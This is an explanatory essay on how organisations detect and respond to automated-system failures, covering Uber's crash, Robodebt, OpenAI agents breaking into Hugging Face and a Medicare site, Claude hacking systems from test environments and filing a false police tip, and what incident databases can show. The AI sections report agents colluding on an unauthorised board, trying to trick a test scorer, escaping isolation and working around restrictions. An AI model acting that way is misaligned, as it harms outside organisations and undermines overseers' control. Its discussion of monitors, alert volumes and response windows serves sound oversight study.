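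Visual Expert, a human factors consultancy, criticises the NTSB for blaming the operator in its statement of probable cause after finding so much wrong at Uber. The criticism seems fair. Looking at a phone is worse than an ordinary lapse of attention, and a different operator might have prevented this crash. But anyone Uber hired would have sat alone in a car that usually drove itself, with managers who rarely checked the recordings, so the company would have been no better at preventing later crashes.

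After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. These changes combine more human oversight with a technical control, so even a long period without crashes could not show which of them helped. The NTSB can't impose rules itself, but in a letter to the federal road safety regulator it identified a need for safety risk management requirements for companies that test automated vehicles on public roads.

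### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme demanded repayments from people who had received welfare benefits. It used a simple automated calculation, not AI, to spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging would assign this person an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits, and the scheme could treat part of the benefits as an overpayment. People in this position had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old.

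Staff used to investigate such mismatches before the government raised a debt. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the finding of the Royal Commission into the scheme that "removing the human element" had been "a key factor in the harm it did". This finding strongly supports human checks, but their value depends on what staff check. If staff had only checked the software's arithmetic, they would have approved the same unlawful debts. The earlier process protected people because staff could find out what a person had earned in each fortnight.

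The scheme also had a legal fault that some officials knew about before it began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, another department, Human Services, developed the proposal, and the social services minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. Because one department was responsible for the law and the other for running the scheme, it was easier for each to treat legality as the other's problem.

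Confusion explains only part of the failure. The commission also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis (reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). A clearer job description does little to stop an official who is willing to conceal legal advice. Independent bodies can provide a check, but the commission found several of them ineffective, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies.

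Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that a tribunal rejected the use of income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. Each decision helped the person who had appealed, but nobody with authority over the scheme treated the decisions as a reason to halt it. The bank in the earlier examples could make the same mistake if it corrected each loan decision that was successfully appealed without asking why so many appeals succeeded.

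Ministers could have stopped the scheme at any time. In its response to the commission, the Australian Government said ministers of the former government bore ultimate responsibility, but the public service and institutional checks had also failed. It accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. IDM reports that the commission called for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. These measures would clarify responsibility but would not by themselves put a person back into each decision.

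### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

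OpenAI had four opportunities to recognise the problem. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and the company's longer technical report describe them in order.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response |
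| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a security evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had compromised an internal software service | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the evaluations and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

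The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, which took place from 11 to 13 July. Staff investigated the alert but allowed the run to continue. OpenAI later wrote in the technical report that it needed to "clarify decision rights" for pausing or ending such activity. This suggests that the on-call staff may not have known when they were supposed to stop a run or who had the final say.

OpenAI also deliberately ran the evaluations without the safeguards it applies to public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their most capable. After the incident, it found that the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. These preliminary experiments suggest that OpenAI needed stronger isolation to make up for the missing safeguards, though they can't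 show that the safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI restricted internet access, strengthened its isolated test environments, paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods. OpenAI is therefore also training its models to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

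It has also made responsibilities clearer. New rules cover when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued unless staff had a reason to stop it.

Agents can still do a lot in 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and a pause could come an hour after detection. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, an average of nearly 600 an hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 194 hours to read them. OpenAI's stated long-term goal is to shut down severe cases automatically, which makes sense at this speed.

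OpenAI also expanded its use of software that checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from the incident, so success on that incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do in June.

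The number of false alarms also matters. If the monitor checked 100,000 runs a day and wrongly raised a severe alert for one in every 1,000, staff would receive 100 false alerts a day. Spending 30 minutes on each would take 50 hours of work a day, giving staff good reason to start dismissing alerts quickly.

For their independent investigation, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

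Their report mostly covers the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. It does not cover OpenAI's earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI is therefore the main source on what staff knew in May and June and why they did not stop the run. The NTSB, by contrast, examined Uber's management as well as its car. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to look for root causes and assess whether a developer's remedies would address them. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

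### The Medicare portal

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in quickly once it had made the connection, but it took much longer to report an earlier incident in Australia. On 19 June 2026, one of its internal agents researching medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

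The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of past agent activity. It waited another 29 days before it told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and sent the message to an address for security tips from the public.

The email arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, and staff noticed it at 2.12 pm on Friday during the agency's "daily sweep" of the inbox. A daily check should have found it within about 24 hours, but this one took almost 36. The agency confirmed the fault on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the breach only nine days after the email. The public learned of it about two weeks after the email, when SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*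 (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information.

Both organisations had people who could act, but the information reached them late. OpenAI could have warned Services Australia in August, and the agency could have repaired the website in June if it had detected the intrusion itself. The email arrived after 83 days, so the agency's slow inbox check caused only a small part of the total delay.

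The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* examined the government's response and found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had well-designed procedures for malicious cyberattacks, but that these were not designed for a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how unusual the breach was, so they were slow to consider its wider importance. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its initial responses "fell short".

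The review recommended that the government consider mandatory deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government went further in November and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

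A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and the law had required it to report within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have heard after 57 days instead of 83. To discover the breach sooner, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents more closely while they were running. A deadline that starts at discovery can also discourage companies from looking for breaches, unless the law requires them to monitor.

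### Claude on the open internet

The Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to search its own records. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have gained internet access, and had found three incidents in which Claude reached the internet from a test environment and hacked into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's controls had not revealed these incidents before the search.

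The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a larger search that put the total at four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic attributed them to a configuration mistake. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. A simple connection test before each run might have exposed the mistake.

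The configuration doesn't account for everything Claude did. Anthropic's own assessment found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was sometimes willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR wide-ranging access for an initial eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI. METR can examine transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to employees, who may share confidential information.

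Anthropic changed its technology and its staffing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious ones. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, even if nobody is watching at the time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before they could return to their previous work.

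In October, Anthropic disclosed another group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to the police in Philadelphia. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

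Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This protects outside websites better than asking staff to watch more closely, as long as the block works. But Anthropic can learn less about how Claude behaves on real websites before it releases a model. Convincing copies of websites could provide some of that information, though Claude might behave differently if it recognised them as copies.

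### Time to detection and choice of remedy

The cases differ greatly in how long it took the responsible organisation to recognise the harm and tell others.

| Case | Time to recognition | Time from recognition to disclosure | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | Immediate | Almost immediate | Second operator, attention monitoring, emergency braking |
| Robodebt | Lawyers identified the legal fault before launch | About five years until a court found the scheme unlawful | Legal framework and independent audits recommended |
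| Hugging Face | 8 days from break-in to OpenAI's alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | 1 day to the public | Stronger isolation, automated monitoring, clearer authority to stop |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | 29 days to the agency, about two more weeks to the public | Reporting duties and a regulator planned |
| False tip to police | About two months, including the time to report it | Included in the two months | No live internet access in internal evaluations |

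Unlike a crash, an intrusion or a wrongful debt may go unnoticed unless someone looks for it. Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. If a bank's tool wrongly rejected loan applicants, they might never know that it had made a mistake, so the situation would be closer to the Medicare case than to the Uber crash.

Organisations that detected problems quickly did not always act quickly. In the Robodebt case, officials had the relevant legal advice but did not act on it for years. At OpenAI, staff saw signs of trouble in May and June. Better monitoring would have helped most in the Medicare case, where OpenAI seems to have learned of the breach only from its later review. For Robodebt, the government mainly needed someone able and willing to halt the scheme.

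In response to the 2026 incidents, the companies relied more on technical limits and automated monitoring than on having people approve each action. That seems right when thousands of agents are acting, but this judgement is based on speed and volume, and nobody has yet compared the new controls with an alternative. Companies also choose remedies under public pressure after an incident, and may prefer ones that are easy to announce.

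A period without incidents won't soon show whether a company's new controls work. A company that has a serious incident once every two years on average has about a 61% chance of getting through any given year without one, even if the new controls do nothing. Unannounced tests would provide evidence faster. For example, OpenAI could simulate a severe alert at a random time and measure how long staff take to pause the run.

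### What incident databases count

Databases collect many more cases than investigators can examine. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. These figures come from the AI Incident Database, whose editors gather mostly public reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. They are separate from the incidents that organisations reported in the AI Index survey.

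AI may be causing more harm, but the rise could also come from wider use, more interest among journalists or more thorough collection by the editors. If the use of AI doubled between the two years and nothing else changed, incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%.

The database also gives each incident one entry, regardless of scale. Robodebt, which affected hundreds of thousands of people, counts the same as the Uber crash, which killed one. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of total harm. It would fall in a year with one more case like Robodebt and ten fewer embarrassing chatbot replies, even though total harm would probably be greater.

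The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a separate monitor that uses AI to classify news stories. Such a monitor can define incidents loosely. For example, OECD's *AI-Powered Cyberwarfare Attacks Impact Australia and UK* (2026) labels a news article an "incident" partly because the article reported that 48% of businesses had suffered AI-powered attacks. That one entry might represent thousands of attacks, and some of the businesses may have been guessing that the attackers used AI. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as its official view.

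Databases are still useful for finding kinds of failure that an organisation has not considered. A bank that is about to give an AI agent access to customer accounts could search for cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, and test whether its own controls would stop its agent from doing the same. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the database is complete.

### Why cases can't give failure rates

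When a control works, there is usually no incident to report. Suppose AI agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions at companies where people review every action, and the reviewers stop 950 of them. If one in ten of the other 50 becomes public, an incident database gains five reports. Human review failed in all five, so a reader who had only these reports might conclude that it was useless, even though it stopped 95% of the harmful actions.

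As with the reports on coding agents that Zhong and colleagues collected, we can't tell from failures which control works better unless we know how often organisations use each one. The comparison is even harder when organisations layer controls, because a harm that one layer misses may leave no public trace if the next layer stops it.

Investigators also know the outcome when they judge earlier decisions. The alert of 27 June looks like an obvious reason to stop the run because a break-in followed it. At the time, the staff who received it had to judge it against all the other alerts they saw. If only one in 200 similar alerts was followed by serious harm, stopping the run every time would have meant 199 unnecessary stops for each useful one. Preventing a break-in might justify that many stops, but investigators can't tell from this case alone how often serious harm follows such alerts.

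Warnings are also easy to find after an incident, as in the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined. People worry about successful projects too, so researchers would have to count the warnings in those projects as well. This matters less in the Robodebt case, because the lawyers' advice was correct whether or not anyone was harmed.

Anthropic's searches are unusual because the number of runs searched is known. There were three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. The real uncertainty is larger, because the runs were not independent and one partner's configuration mistake could affect many of them.

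The larger search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, a rate some 2,600 times lower than in the smaller search. The larger search probably included many transcripts in which Claude had little opportunity to reach the internet, and Claude did not become that much safer between the two searches. Anyone quoting such a rate therefore needs to say which runs it covers.

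Even the narrower figure measures only how often incidents occurred. To calculate how often the controls failed when Claude tried to do something harmful, Anthropic would also have to count the attempts that its controls blocked.
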